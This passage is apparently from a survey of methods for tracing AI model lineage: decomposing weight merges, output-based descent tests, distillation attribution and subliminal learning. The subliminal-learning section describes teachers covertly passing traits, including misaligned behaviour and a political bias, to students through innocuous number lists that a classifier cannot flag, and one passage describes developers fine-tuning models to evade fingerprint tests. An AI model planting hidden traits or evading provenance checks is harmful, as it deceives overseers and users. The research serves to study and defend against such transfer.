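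A single fit to all the samples gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356 and a gain of 0.78, so the tool reported a merge. The shares do not match the recipe, whose curves both average 0.5, probably because the layers where the parents differ most have more influence on a pooled fit. For a merge like this one, the layer-by-layer shares are more reliable.

Monarch is a DARE-TIES merge of three fine-tunes. Its recipe appears on Hugging Face's *Monarch-7B* page.

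| Model | Published share | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OmniTruthyBeagle | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| NeuBeagle | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0 | −0.01 |

The tool estimated the shares to within 0.011 but could not confirm the merge. The gain was only 0.219, and the tool labelled the result ambiguous. The recipe keeps about 60% of each update's entries. At that density, DARE typically introduces an error equal to 82% of an entry's own size, and no mixture of the parents can explain this noise. Two of the parents also had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, which makes the standard errors of their shares about six times as large, but the errors stay small because there are so many samples.

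For AlphaMonarch, the candidates were Monarch and two decoys. The fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000, correctly indicating a single parent. Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch the immediate ancestor, but Hugging Face's *AlphaMonarch-7B* page names NeuralMonarch as the parent, and Hugging Face's *NeuralMonarch-7B* page describes that model as a fine-tune of Monarch. Monarch is therefore AlphaMonarch's grandparent. A share of 1 shows that a candidate is the closest ancestor on the list, but the real parent may not be on it.

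### Where decomposition fails

An incomplete list of candidates can also produce a false recipe. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out AlphaMonarch's true ancestor and offered more distant ones, one of these received a share of 0.44. The gain was too low for the tool to report a merge, but a false recipe can also have a high gain. If an investigator tests Mix against Base and Med without Code, the fit is half Base and half Med, with a gain of 50%. The tool would correctly report that Mix is a merge but would list Base as a parent instead of Code. An investigator who already knows the shares and all the parents but one can calculate the missing parent, here Code = 2 × Mix − Med.

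Finding candidate parents is hard because the main scanner flags a possible merge only when a model matches two different families. Most merges combine fine-tunes of one base. The scanner classed AlphaMonarch, for example, only as a member of the Mistral family. Someone has to suspect a merge and name possible parents before the decomposition can begin.

Closely correlated parents are a more basic problem. The tool warns if two task vectors have a correlation above 0.95, and such pairs occur in public repositories. Li and colleagues list three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from three accounts, whose updates have cosine similarities of 0.9999 or higher with each other. If someone merged two of them, it would be practically impossible to tell from the weights how much each contributed.

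The tool rejects merges that change the number of layers, such as by stacking layers from two models. Layer 20 of such a merge may be a copy of layer 12 of a parent, so a fit that compares layers at the same position would be meaningless. A method that handled these merges would first have to work out which layers correspond.

### Other tests of merged models

In a small experiment with MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues took three unrelated vision transformers, averaged each pair, and fine-tuned five copies of every original and every average. They sorted the 30 resulting models into the correct six groups, then found each merged group's parents by its cosine similarity to the centres of the original groups.

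| Merge | ImageNet model | DINO | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet model + DINO | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet model + MAE | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO + MAE | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

The method identified every parent, but the cosines don't measure each parent's share of the merge, since all these merges were half and half. When two parents' weight vectors are at right angles, the longer one has the higher cosine with their average. The first row implies that the ImageNet model's vector is about five times as long as DINO's, and the other two rows together imply nearly the same ratio. The experiment was easier than most real cases because the parents were unrelated and non-parents scored almost zero.

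The cosine is much less informative when the parents share a base model. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares one merged model with its three parents, Shisa-gamma-7B, WizardMath-7B and Abel-7B, and reports weight cosines of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. These values show that the merged model is related to all three, but a model from the same base that wasn't part of the merge could score just as high.

Li and colleagues tested whether their method could identify a merged model as a descendant of its base model. The method compares two models using a third from the same family. A parent's descendants lie in different directions from it, while a child's parent and siblings lie in roughly the same direction from it. With one such comparison, the method correctly identified 96 to 97% of TIES and SLERP merges as descendants of the base. It does not try to identify the fine-tuned models that were merged.

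Neither of these 2026 studies estimates shares, so the evidence that anyone can recover a recipe comes mainly from Bin Adil and Aamir's own three tests. Hugging Face hosts harder cases, such as a DARE-TIES merge built on the small model LFM2.5-350M that keeps only 38% of one parent's update. At that rate, the typical error in an entry would be about 1.3 times the entry's size. This kind of noise may become more common, because *Darwin Family* (2026), which describes an automated evolutionary search for merged models, found that DARE-TIES consistently outperformed SLERP.

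Some models called merges inherit weights from only one parent. FuseLLM combines Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT by training on their output probabilities. *AttnDiff* reports that FuseLLM's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2, 0.0194 with OpenLLaMA and 0.0000 with MPT. The paper's method, which compares attention patterns, gives OpenLLaMA and MPT scores of about 0.79, but these scores are evidence that the two models contributed to FuseLLM only if unrelated models score clearly lower.

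## Testing for descent from a model's outputs

An investigator who doubts the origin of a commercial chat service usually has only the model's replies, and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Outputs contain much less information than weights, but a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text in the same way as its parent, and several tests use that tendency. TRACE, for example, uses probabilities to order the members of a known family. The methods below mostly test whether a model belongs to the family in the first place.

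### Trees drawn from next tokens

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by choosing some genes and measuring how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each population. In PhyloLM, a model plays the part of a population, a prompt plays the part of a gene, and the possible next tokens are its alleles. If P₁(a|g) is the probability that model 1 continues prompt g with token a, Nei's formula gives the similarity of two models as

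S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

Each sum runs over all prompts and tokens. The distance is D = −ln S. S is the same cosine that other methods apply to weights, but computed on lists of probabilities.

For a prompt with two possible next tokens, model 1 might give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, model 2 might give 0.6 and 0.4, and model 3 might give 0.1 and 0.9.

- Models 1 and 2: S = (0.42 + 0.12) / √(0.58 × 0.52) = 0.983, so D ≈ 0.02.
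- Models 1 and 3: S = (0.07 + 0.27) / √(0.58 × 0.82) = 0.493, so D ≈ 0.71.
- Models 2 and 3: S = (0.06 + 0.36) / √(0.52 × 0.82) = 0.643, so D ≈ 0.44.

One prompt is not enough to draw a tree. The path from model 1 to model 3 through model 2 has a length of 0.46, shorter than the direct distance of 0.71, and no tree with non-negative branch lengths can reproduce that. Nei's distances add up along a path only if the successive changes are at right angles, because the similarities then multiply and their logarithms add. With only two tokens, the changes can't be at right angles, but changes spread over many prompts can come much closer.

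Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts and sampled 32 continuations of each. They made the prompts by cutting off lines of mathematical text or code after 20 to 100 characters. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "May the force be with", would make all models look the same. Models divide words into tokens differently, so the method can compare the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token.

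A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. Let r(i) be the sum of model i's distances to all the others. With n models, the algorithm joins the pair that has the lowest value of

(n − 2) D(i, j) − r(i) − r(j)

The algorithm replaces the pair with a new branching point, calculates that point's distances to the remaining models, and repeats the process. Subtracting the sums keeps a heavily altered model with its siblings. Suppose A and B are siblings, as are C and D, and that B and D have changed a great deal. The distances are 5 for A–B and C–D, 3 for A–C, 6 for A–D and B–C, and 9 for B–D. The closest pair is A and C, which are not siblings. The formula gives −24 for each pair of siblings and −22 for every other pair, so the algorithm joins siblings.

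Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with documented histories, the method reproduced the true tree when it used mathematical prompts, but with code prompts it got the branches right and the root wrong. In the larger trees, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters, while OPT, Pythia, Falcon and some GPT-3 models were mixed together. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models have separately trained weights, but their developers all used versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The trees therefore reflect similar training as well as descent.

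The distances also helped predict scores on six benchmarks. For each family, Yax and colleagues fitted a regression to the other families and used it to predict that family's scores. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.68, and the predictions accounted for about half the variation between models. The method could give a rough first estimate of an untested model's scores, using about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

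The trees have no reliable root, so they do not show the direction of inheritance. Neighbour joining also places every model at the tip of a branch, because biologists normally study living species whose common ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B therefore appears next to its descendants, when it should be at the point where they divide. With perfect distances its branch would have a length of zero, but noise in real measurements can hide this. Chat services add another problem by inserting hidden text around the user's prompt. Yax and colleagues could query only 14 of the 45 closed models without such additions, and they drew a separate tree for the rest.

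### Comparison with unrelated models

A tree always places a model next to something, even if none of the other models is a relative. To decide whether a similarity is high enough to indicate descent, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare it with the similarity of unrelated models. Their test needs only generated text and has four steps:

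1. Draw a large number of short random prompts, avoiding any with a predictable continuation.
2. Record the first token that each model produces: the suspect, the claimed parent and a set of unrelated "control" models of a similar kind.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the claimed parent, and the share on which it agrees with each control.
4. Test whether the agreement with the claimed parent is significantly higher than the agreement with every control. Report descent only if it is.

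Suppose the suspect model agrees with the claimed parent on 50% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. If we treat the two shares as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors. Chance in the choice of prompts could hardly explain a gap that large, but similar training data could if none of the controls was trained on such data. With the same percentages, using 10,000 prompts would raise the gap to 14 standard errors without making descent a more likely explanation. The p-value accounts only for the sampling of prompts, and the inference from similarity to descent depends on the choice of controls.

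The test did well on two benchmarks containing more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95% of the relationships it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real relationships (its recall).

Precision would be lower in a search where few candidates are related. Suppose a test detects 85% of related pairs and wrongly flags 7% of unrelated pairs as related. If half of all pairs are related, 92% of the pairs it flags are related. If only one pair in a hundred is related, that falls to 11%. The published precision is therefore relevant to checking a specific accusation, but not to scanning a repository for possible parents.

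### Prompts chosen to tell families apart

Random prompts are inefficient because many of them get similar answers from unrelated models. An investigator who has the claimed parent's weights can instead search for prompts that the parent answers in an unusual way. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LLMPrint.

For each prompt, LLMPrint chooses two tokens and starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". A search algorithm then adds a string of tokens and adjusts it until the base model gives the first token a slightly higher probability than the second. The small margin helps distinguish the base from unrelated models, which could easily rank the second token higher. The search also tries to make the first token at least as likely as all tokens outside the pair combined, to reduce the chance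 that fine-tuning makes a third token the most likely.

The test uses about 300 such prompts, each giving one preference, and the suspect's score is the share of these preferences it reproduces. The threshold is μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of models known to be unrelated, and z sets how strict the test is. An investigator with grey-box access reads the two tokens' probabilities directly, while one with black-box access sends each prompt about 100 times and counts how often each token comes first.

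Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models, with 463 post-trained and 230 quantized suspects.

| Access | Post-trained descendants detected | Quantized descendants detected | Highest false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey-box | 90–97% | 88–96% | 0.6% |
| Black-box | 87–96% | 81–98% | 1.5% |

Quantized copies were no easier to detect than post-trained models, which is surprising because quantization is not meant to change behaviour. The small margins may explain this, since rounding the weights could reverse a slight preference. All the unrelated suspects descended from the other four base models, so the experiment does not show whether LLMPrint can distinguish a model's descendants from its siblings. Constructing the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 GPU-hours, and a black-box test requires 30,000 queries.

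In the study of manuscripts, scholars infer that two copies have a common source if they share unusual variants. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), which takes its name from that field, looks for unusual wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers start with 3,000 questions from MMLU and ask the source model each one four times, rotating the order of the options. They keep a question if the source picks the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations and an unrelated model picks it in fewer than half. From these they select the 40 questions on which the source's preference is strong and the unrelated model seldom agrees.

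The investigator then asks the suspect the same 40 questions in all four rotations. The suspect's score is the share of its 160 answers that match the source's choice. Building the test requires the source's token probabilities, but the suspect only has to produce text. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with Qwen2.5-7B on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and the separately pretrained Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. On 40 random questions, they agreed with it on 32 and 21.

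The full test used 56 public models in seven families. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 source models with all the others, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate corresponds to only about seven unrelated pairs, so the 87.8% figure is less certain than it looks. Two siblings also count as a related pair, so the figure measures how well Stemma detects membership of the same family.

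The other methods did far worse in this test than their own authors had reported:

| Method | Pretrained sources | Instruction-tuned sources | All sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stemma | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.775 | 0.617 |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | 0.461 | 0.722 | 0.556 |
| LLMPrint | 0.428 | 0.615 | 0.516 |

Hu, Jiang and colleagues had reported AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 for LLMPrint. Much of the difference probably comes from the format of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to the pretrained sources but used chat templates, which add markers and sometimes a system message, for most of the suspects. A method that compares exact next tokens may respond to this extra text more than to descent. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text for every model, the AUC of Nikolić and colleagues' test rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965,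 although Stemma still detected more related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anyone investigating a commercial chat service is likely to face the harder case, in which the formats differ, because the service adds its own template.

Stemma was also robust to changes in deployment. Zhang and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned models different system prompts, role-play instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings. Across 1,260 pairs, the AUC was 0.995.

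ZeroPrint, the second method in the table, measures how a model's answers change when a few words in the prompt are replaced with words of similar meaning. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each answer into a vector and estimate a matrix that relates changes in the prompt to changes in the answer. They argue that this matrix reveals more about the weights than the answers do, because a network's non-linear functions discard information. Their proof covers only a single artificial neuron with normally distributed input and relies on an approximation, so experiments are needed to show whether the advantage holds for a language model when the matrix is estimated from a limited number of queries. They report better results than earlier black-box methods on the LeafBench benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, however, ZeroPrint's overall AUC of 0.617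 was below the 0.665 of LLMmap, an older method that recognises models from their answers to selected queries.

### Many possible ancestors

Most of these tests examine one claimed parent at a time, so testing more candidates produces more false matches, as with the modelDNA scanner. A model may also have several true ancestors, such as a base model and an intermediate fine-tune. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore test all the candidates together and return a set of possible ancestors, which may be empty.

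The procedure calculates each candidate's average distance from the target over many prompts, comparing either next tokens or the meaning of longer answers. It then tests the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally distant. For each prompt, it randomly shuffles the distances among the candidates, and it repeats this 1,000 times to see how close the closest candidate would come by chance. If the actual closest candidate is closer than the closest one in at least 95% of the shuffles, the procedure moves it to the set of ancestors and tests the remaining candidates again. It stops when no remaining candidate passes the test.

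Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. The theorem's conditions concern the sampling of prompts and the variation in the distances. They do not require an ancestor to be closer to the target than unrelated candidates are, but the method relies on that closeness, so the guarantee can apply only to ancestors that the target still resembles. If retraining had made the only ancestor as distant from the target as every other candidate, the null hypothesis would be true, and the procedure would usually return an empty set.

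The null hypothesis also fits unrelated models poorly. Some will agree with the target more than others because of their size or training data, and with enough prompts a test for equal distance should detect this and add them to the set. However, the sets stayed small when Qiu and colleagues tested 455 models of up to 3 billion parameters with 100,000 prompts. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. When none was an ancestor, the average p-value was above 0.85, although an exact test of a true null hypothesis would average about 0.5. The test is evidently more conservative than the theory describes, so it seems best to treat the 96% as a measured success rate rather than a guaranteed one.

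The candidates in these experiments were true ancestors and randomly chosen unrelated models. A real search would also include siblings of the target, which may resemble it as much as a true ancestor does. The method has not yet been shown to exclude siblings.

### The order of the training data

All the tests described so far infer descent from similar behaviour. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead look for a trace of one particular training run. A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of erased writing. Somewhat similarly, later training weakens a language model's memory of earlier examples without removing it completely. A model therefore tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to examples from late in its training, and its descendants inherit this pattern.

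To run the test, the developer of the original model samples the model's training examples and obtains the log-probability the suspect assigns to each. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between these log-probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. If the suspect descends from the original, ρ should be positive.

The p-value comes from the fact that developers normally shuffle their training data. Suppose there are only four examples. They could have appeared in 24 orders, all equally likely. If the suspect is independent of the training run, its ranking of the examples has nothing to do with the order that happened to be drawn, so the chance of a perfect match is 1/24, or about 0.04. With n examples, the test converts the correlation into

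t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and compares it with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A correlation of 0.02 is too small to see in a few examples. With 10,000 examples it gives t = 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.02, and with 100,000 it gives t = 6.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

The reasoning resembles that of Zhu and colleagues' test for weights, which shuffles a model's hidden units, but here the developer shuffled the training data before training began. Similar training data cannot raise the false positive rate above the stated rate, because an independent model has no information about the order. For example, two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia were trained on almost the same text, one with duplicates removed. The version without duplicates showed a clear correlation with its own training order, while the other version's correlation with that order was close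 to zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. With a threshold that low, a developer could test a million independent models with a 1% chance of any false match. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the test becomes more sensitive if the developer subtracts an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities from the suspect's. Potts, a co-author, reports in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026) that the test also works on models made by averaging weights, and that the developer can estimate the suspect's probabilities from samples of its text.

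The developer can also test text from a model they cannot query, such as the posts of a social media account. One approach divides the training data into consecutive blocks and checks whether the text shares more phrases with the later blocks. This needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other approach makes copies of the original model by repeating the last part of its training run, for example the last 1%, on reshuffled data. If the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the copies, it probably came from the original or a descendant. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the retraining is expensive for a large model.

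The main obstacle is access to the training order. The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish theirs, but Alibaba and Meta do not. Only those two companies could therefore test for descent from their own models, Qwen and Llama, and others would have to trust their records. The order must also have been random. If a developer saves selected text for the end of training, as the OLMo team did, an independent model might also predict that text better than earlier text. In that case, the test should use examples from a single shuffled stage.

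A low p-value shows that the suspect depends on the training order, but it doesn't prove that the suspect inherited weights. A new model trained from random weights on Pythia's published data in the published order could show the same correlation.

### Shared data, heavy retraining and evasion

Shared training data is the most serious source of false positives for similarity-based tests. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a real parent and its derivative, so no similarity threshold can classify both pairs correctly. More careful controls help. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, included three Qwen models that Alibaba pretrained separately with similar architectures and methods, and Stemma's score still separated most related pairs from unrelated ones.

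Heavy retraining can instead hide a real descendant. The post-trained descendants that LLMPrint missed had usually lost much of their parent's general ability. Among those of Mistral 7B, scores on common benchmarks had fallen by about 20%. Hu, Jiang and colleagues attribute the misses to this damage rather than to a weakness in the fingerprint, but either way an investigator would fail to identify the descendant. Stemma could also miss a descendant that has improved, since a model that learns the correct answers no longer repeats its parent's mistakes. Comparing weights seems to work better after heavy retraining. Zhu and colleagues' tests still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

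Most of these results assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also considered a developer who fine-tunes a model to reverse the preferences that LLMPrint checks. A developer who knew the exact prompts and token pairs could escape detection completely, but one who knew only the general method almost always failed. The prompts therefore have to stay secret until the investigator uses them. Stemma draws its questions from a public exam, so a developer who doesn't know which 40 questions matter could still change a model's answers to the whole exam.

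The evidence for the newest methods comes mainly from the researchers who developed them, including the evidence for Stemma's accuracy, the training-order test's ability to detect descendants, and PhyloLM's trees and benchmark predictions. Qiu and colleagues ran part of their evaluation on Nikolić and colleagues' benchmark, but they extended it themselves. LLMPrint's AUC fell from above 0.94 to about 0.52 in a rival's experiment, which shows how much such figures can depend on the choice of suspects and prompt formats. False positives are less of a concern for the training-order test, because its p-value follows from the shuffling and does not depend on a benchmark.

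## Descent through training on another model's outputs

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has two ancestors, but comparing weights can reveal only one of them. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned it on answers from DeepSeek-R1, its own much larger reasoning model. Those answers include reasoning traces, the long working that R1 writes out before giving a result. The 7B model therefore got its weights from Qwen and much of its approach to problems from R1. DeepSeek made a 1.5B model in the same way from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

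None of R1's weights went into either model. The weight tests described earlier would link both to Qwen but not to R1, just as distilled students appeared unrelated to their teachers under Thakur and Khoury's score. A complete lineage graph would need two kinds of arrow, one for weights and one for training data. Data arrows can join models of any size or architecture, and several can lead to the same model. Dream-7B, for instance, learned from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

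### Recognising a teacher by its phrasing

Some developers name their teachers. To find one that a developer has not named, an investigator can look for habits of writing that the student picked up. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, describe a method for this called SCOUT. It needs only text from the suspect and from a list of candidate teachers, and it has four steps:

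1. Put the same prompts, usually 200, to the suspect and to every candidate.
2. Replace each word in the answers with its part of speech, and count every run of three to five tags. A candidate's average counts form its profile. Discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least among the candidates.
3. For each prompt i, compute the distance δᵢ(S, T) between suspect S's answer and candidate T's profile, which is 1 minus their cosine.
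4. Normalise the distances and choose the candidate with the lowest score.

The normalised score is

Z(S, T) = average over i of [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

Here μᵢ(T) is the average distance from T's profile to the other candidates' answers to the same prompt, and σ(T) is the standard deviation of those distances over all prompts. Suppose a suspect is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.32 from candidate B. If the other candidates are on average 0.31 from A and 0.42 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, the scores are −0.2 for A and −2.0 for B. A is slightly closer to the suspect, but A's style is also close to the other candidates' styles, so the method picks B. It can also abstain if the two best scores are too close together.

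These writing habits are often easy to see. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B writes headings such as "## Step 2", Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes "let me", and an older Llama model ended 140 of 200 answers with a sentence expressing hope that the answer was correct. R1 tends to write "Hmmm" and open with "Alright, so I have".

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on the two R1 distillations, the two Qwen base models that the distillations started from, and twelve public models that other developers had made from the distillations. Ten of those twelve were trained further by reward or self-play, without any new R1 answers. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1, out of ten candidates, with two sets of prompts of each kind. PoS Templates is an earlier classifier that uses similar patterns, and DistillDetect compares the suspected model's token probabilities with those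 of an earlier checkpoint.

| Method | Mathematics prompts | Conversation prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| PoS Templates | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| DistillDetect, using the Qwen base | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, using the R1 distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

SCOUT also traced both distilled parents to R1 rather than to their Qwen bases. For each model, Jang and colleagues then measured how far R1's score stood out from the other candidates' scores and subtracted the same measure for the Qwen base. The difference was positive in both parents and all twelve descendants. It had grown since the distillation in seven descendants on one set of mathematics prompts and in three on the other. Later training therefore often weakened R1's signature but did not remove it.

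All twelve descendants come from two parents and one teacher, so they amount to far fewer than twelve independent tests. In thirteen other public training histories, with five different teachers, the margin stayed positive at every checkpoint after distillation. The retrospective test also required SCOUT to choose one of the candidates. Jang and colleagues tested abstention only on students they had newly trained. With the true teacher on the list, SCOUT identified it for 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students, and with the teacher removed, it abstained every time. Zero errors in 19 trials is still consistent with a true error rate of about 15%. The normalisation doesn't always help. When the acceptance threshold was applied to a teacher not used to set it, raw distances gave 68 correct decisions out of 76 on mathematics, and the full score gave 58.

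SCOUT's accuracy falls sharply when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher. For example, a student trained on the answers of an R1 distillation might well look like a student of R1. Later fine-tuning on a different model's answers can also erase the signature, so a developer may have used a teacher's outputs even if there is no match.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared models' internal activations and did not find the expected effect of distillation. The paper uses pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" to find the direction in which a model's activations differ most between the true and false versions. This direction varies with the category of fact, but the arrangement of the categories was similar in all 91 pairs of the 14 small models tested, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement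 error. Vicidomini had predicted that shared distillation would explain the similarity, but two models trained from scratch without a teacher ranked above both distilled families.

This result is compatible with SCOUT's. Fine-tuning on R1's answers directly trains a student to reproduce R1's phrasing, whereas models seem to develop similar truth directions with or without a teacher. A property that nearly all models have can't identify a teacher, though other internal properties might.

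### Subliminal learning

An investigator can see a teacher's phrasing in the text that a student trains on. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher can also pass on a trait that does not appear in the text. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which runs as follows:

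1. Give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that is not a plain list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

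A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a favourite animal names that animal more often than a control does. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher generated code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 lists per teacher. The largest effects came from a new category, politicians. Students of a Qwen teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the controls. The bias was hard to detect in the data. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance.

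### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. Let θ₀ be the weights from which teacher and student both start, and suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's output. If it starts at θ₀ and minimises the squared error, its first step of gradient descent, with step size η, is

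s = η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened a trait, a small enough step s strengthens the same trait in the student, unless JΔ is zero, which means that the change did not affect the unrelated outputs.

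Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The trait depends only on a, the unrelated output is a + b, and the teacher's a has risen by 1. To match the teacher's output, a student with the same starting weights has to raise a + b by 1, and gradient descent does this by raising each weight by 0.5. The student acquires half the trait, although its training never measured the trait. In a model with different starting weights, the same output might depend on b − a. Gradient descent would then lower a by 0.5, which would move the student away from the trait.

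*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as local. The theorem assumes that the teacher has not moved far from the shared start, and its guarantee covers only the student's first step. A larger change to the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of that change that the student recovers over many steps.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked what happens after the first step, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same initial weights to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student saw no digits during training,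 it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the teacher's extra outputs change only because they share earlier layers with the digit outputs.

The gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for classifying digits were slightly aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, at least, a slight alignment sustained over many steps causes the transfer.

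Language models fit the theorem's assumptions less closely, because the student usually sees only sampled text and trains through an adapter. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's system prompt shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and that fine-tuning the student on numbers the teacher generated produces a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

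This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to Qwen's activations did not make it name the animal, and students didn't acquire a preference for these animals either. Directions were also specific to a model. A direction from Qwen helped predict numbers generated by the biased Qwen teacher, but the corresponding direction from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

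### Transfer between different base models

If subliminal learning strictly required a shared starting point, it would be a test of common ancestry. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because only a model with the same internal structure can recover a preference from the shift it causes in random-looking numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a common base model.

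Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement most thoroughly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, changing one shared property at a time. They used small Pythia and OLMo models whose initial weights, training data and data order are known. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

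| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer in every row is statistically distinguishable from chance, so it does not require a shared start. It is far stronger with one, and the medians understate the difference by leaving out the students that failed to beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Among OLMo models, sharing initial weights but not training data gave a median gain of 2.1 points, while sharing data but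 not initial weights gave 3.4. Identical initial weights may therefore matter less than ending pretraining in the same place.

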